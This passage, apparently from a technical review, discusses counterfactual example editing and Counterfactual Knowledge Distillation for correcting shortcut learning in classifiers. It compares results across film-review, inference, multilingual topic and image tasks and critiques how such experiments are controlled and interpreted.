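More recent results still differ by task. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a small language model, OLMo2-7B, revise each edit until the edit flipped a classifier's label or the model reached a limit on attempts. They tried several kinds of feedback to guide the revisions, so the last column gives ranges.

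| Task | No edits | Human edits | Language-model edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 77.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–93.1% |
| News topics | 66.9% | not available | 77.9–81.8% |
| Inference, second sentence edited | 40.9% | 58.4% | 37.5–44.1% |

The language model's edits helped as much as the human edits on film reviews but barely helped on inference, where the human edits show that improvement was possible. The models trained with edits were also trained on more examples than the baseline. Without a control like the one Huang and colleagues used, it is unclear how much of the gain on reviews and news came from the edits rather than the extra data.

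In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for inference and for sorting sentences by topic, such as travel or health. They used six languages and edits from three language models, which gives 18 comparisons for each task and setting. The table counts how often accuracy rose and fell when they added edits in the language of the text, and leaves out ties.

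| Training data | Test set | Inference: rose, fell | Topic: rose, fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Ordinary | 5, 13 | 3, 12 |
| English only | Edited by people | 4, 12 | 14, 4 |
| All six languages | Ordinary | 14, 4 | 8, 9 |
| All six languages | Edited by people | 7, 7 | 12, 3 |

With English-only training, the edits usually lowered inference accuracy on both ordinary and human-edited test texts. With training in all six languages, they usually raised it on ordinary texts, though accuracy in Swahili fell with all three editors. For topics, the edits usually helped on human-edited texts but not on ordinary ones. The differences were often small, and the scores on human-edited texts move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests there were only about 50 examples per language.

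Wrong labels are part of the problem. The language model that wrote each edit also labelled it, and many edits flipped a classifier's answer without changing the text enough to change a person's. Such an edit can be a valid counterfactual explanation but a mislabelled training example. When Wang and colleagues removed edits that merely copied the original or were in the wrong language, inference accuracy in English, Arabic, German and Spanish rose by a further 0.2 to 1.2 points.

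A second model can check the labels. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training data for small models that judge whether an answer meets a criterion. One language model rewrites an answer to reverse the verdict, and a different one compares the two versions. The pair stays in the data only if the second model reaches the same verdict whichever version comes first. This removes inconsistent verdicts, but not those of a model that consistently misapplies the criterion. All these studies used edits to train classifiers or judges. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation has received little attention in fine-tuning general language models.

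### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

The edits described so far change a feature that somebody has chosen. The follicle study by Bender and colleagues uses a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which starts from the classifier's own weaknesses. It has four steps:

1. Search for a small change to a training image that flips the classifier's label. Bender and colleagues use SCE, the search method that did well on the images of squares.
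2. Show both versions to a teacher, who says whether the class itself has changed.
3. If it has, give the edited image the new label. If it hasn't, give it the original label.
4. Add the edited images to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a HappyFaces classifier relies on the word in the picture instead of the facial expression. A successful counterfactual search on a smiling face would change HAPPY to SAD. A teacher who cares about the expression would still label the picture happy, and it would enter the training data as a conflict input. The teacher has to recognise that changing the word doesn't change the class, but nobody has to suspect the word in advance.

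The paper is inconsistent about step 4. In the text, this step adds every edited image to the training data with its proper label, but in the algorithm box it adds only the images for which the classifier's prediction did not change. In the second version, a classifier that already uses the right feature would get no new training images.

Bender and colleagues tried four kinds of teacher. The first was a person who looked at pairs of images and accepted or rejected each edit. The second, an "oracle", was another classifier trained on data without the artificial correlation. The third compared the changed pixels with a map of the relevant region, and the fourth was a random teacher used as a control.

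The main experiments used the oracle. Accuracy in the table is the average over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The first four datasets had 1,000 training images and a correlation setting of 0.96, where 1 means the shortcut always matches the label.

| Task | Shortcut | Original classifier | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
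| Smile | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The method also worked on the squares and smiles when the correlation was complete, as in HappyFaces. The two main alternatives can't run in that case because they need some examples that break the correlation.

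Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because they gave the best competing methods correct labels for the shortcut. But the oracle also had an advantage, since it had learned from data in which the shortcut no longer matched the class. A developer with such data could train the classifier on them directly. The oracle is best understood as a stand-in for a knowledgeable person. Bender and colleagues tested an actual person only on the squares, at a weaker correlation of 0.6. In that test the person, the oracle and the map all improved the classifier, and the oracle helped most.

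The random teacher reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images. The drop shows that wrong labels are harmful, but not what extra images would do without them. A better control is a method in the same study that altered images at random with a diffusion model. It raised accuracy on the squares only from 51.1% to 54.9%, but it reached 63.1% on smiles, so extra images may account for some of the gain there.

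*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) reduces the work of judging thousands of pairs by grouping edits that change an image in the same way and asking a person for one decision per group. With 20 kinds of change, five classifiers and 50 edits of each kind, a person would make 20 decisions instead of 5,000. But if a group mixed two kinds of change, one decision could mislabel many images. A follow-up, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), also asks for one decision per kind of change. It cites an argument that a person is needed exactly when the training data alone can't settle a question, which is the case in HappyFaces.

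### What retraining reveals about the original classifier

A classifier's accuracy after training on conflict inputs doesn't show whether it used the shortcut before. Suppose two developers start with different HappyFaces classifiers, one that uses only the expression and one that uses only the word. Both retrain on all four combinations of expression and word, labelled by expression. If the training works, both finish with a classifier that uses the expression.

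On a balanced test, the improvement is zero for the first developer and 50 points for the second. But the improvements differ only because the starting scores differ, and measuring those scores already tests the original classifiers directly.

An improvement on ordinary test data is even harder to interpret. The classifier may have stopped using the shortcut, or it may have benefited from more varied examples, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. CFKD improved classifiers even when the class and the known shortcut were uncorrelated. Bender and colleagues attribute some of that gain to other, unidentified shortcuts. They may be right, but the gain doesn't show what those shortcuts were.

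A failed repair also doesn't show that the classifier ignores the suspected feature. In the squares experiment, the classifier was relying on the background, but when Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with either of two older search methods, ACE and DiME, accuracy stayed at 51.1% because the searches didn't produce useful edits. On the tissue images, DiME reduced accuracy from 55.3% to 48.4%.

The developer learns more from the teacher's verdicts in the first round than from the result of retraining, because those verdicts concern the original classifier. If most of the changes that flip the classifier's label leave the input's class unchanged, something other than the intended concept can control its output. To find out how much the suspected feature matters, the developer still has to change that feature alone and measure the classifier's response before retraining. The developer should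 also keep some conflict inputs, preferably from a different editor, out of the training data so that the same test can be run on the new classifier.
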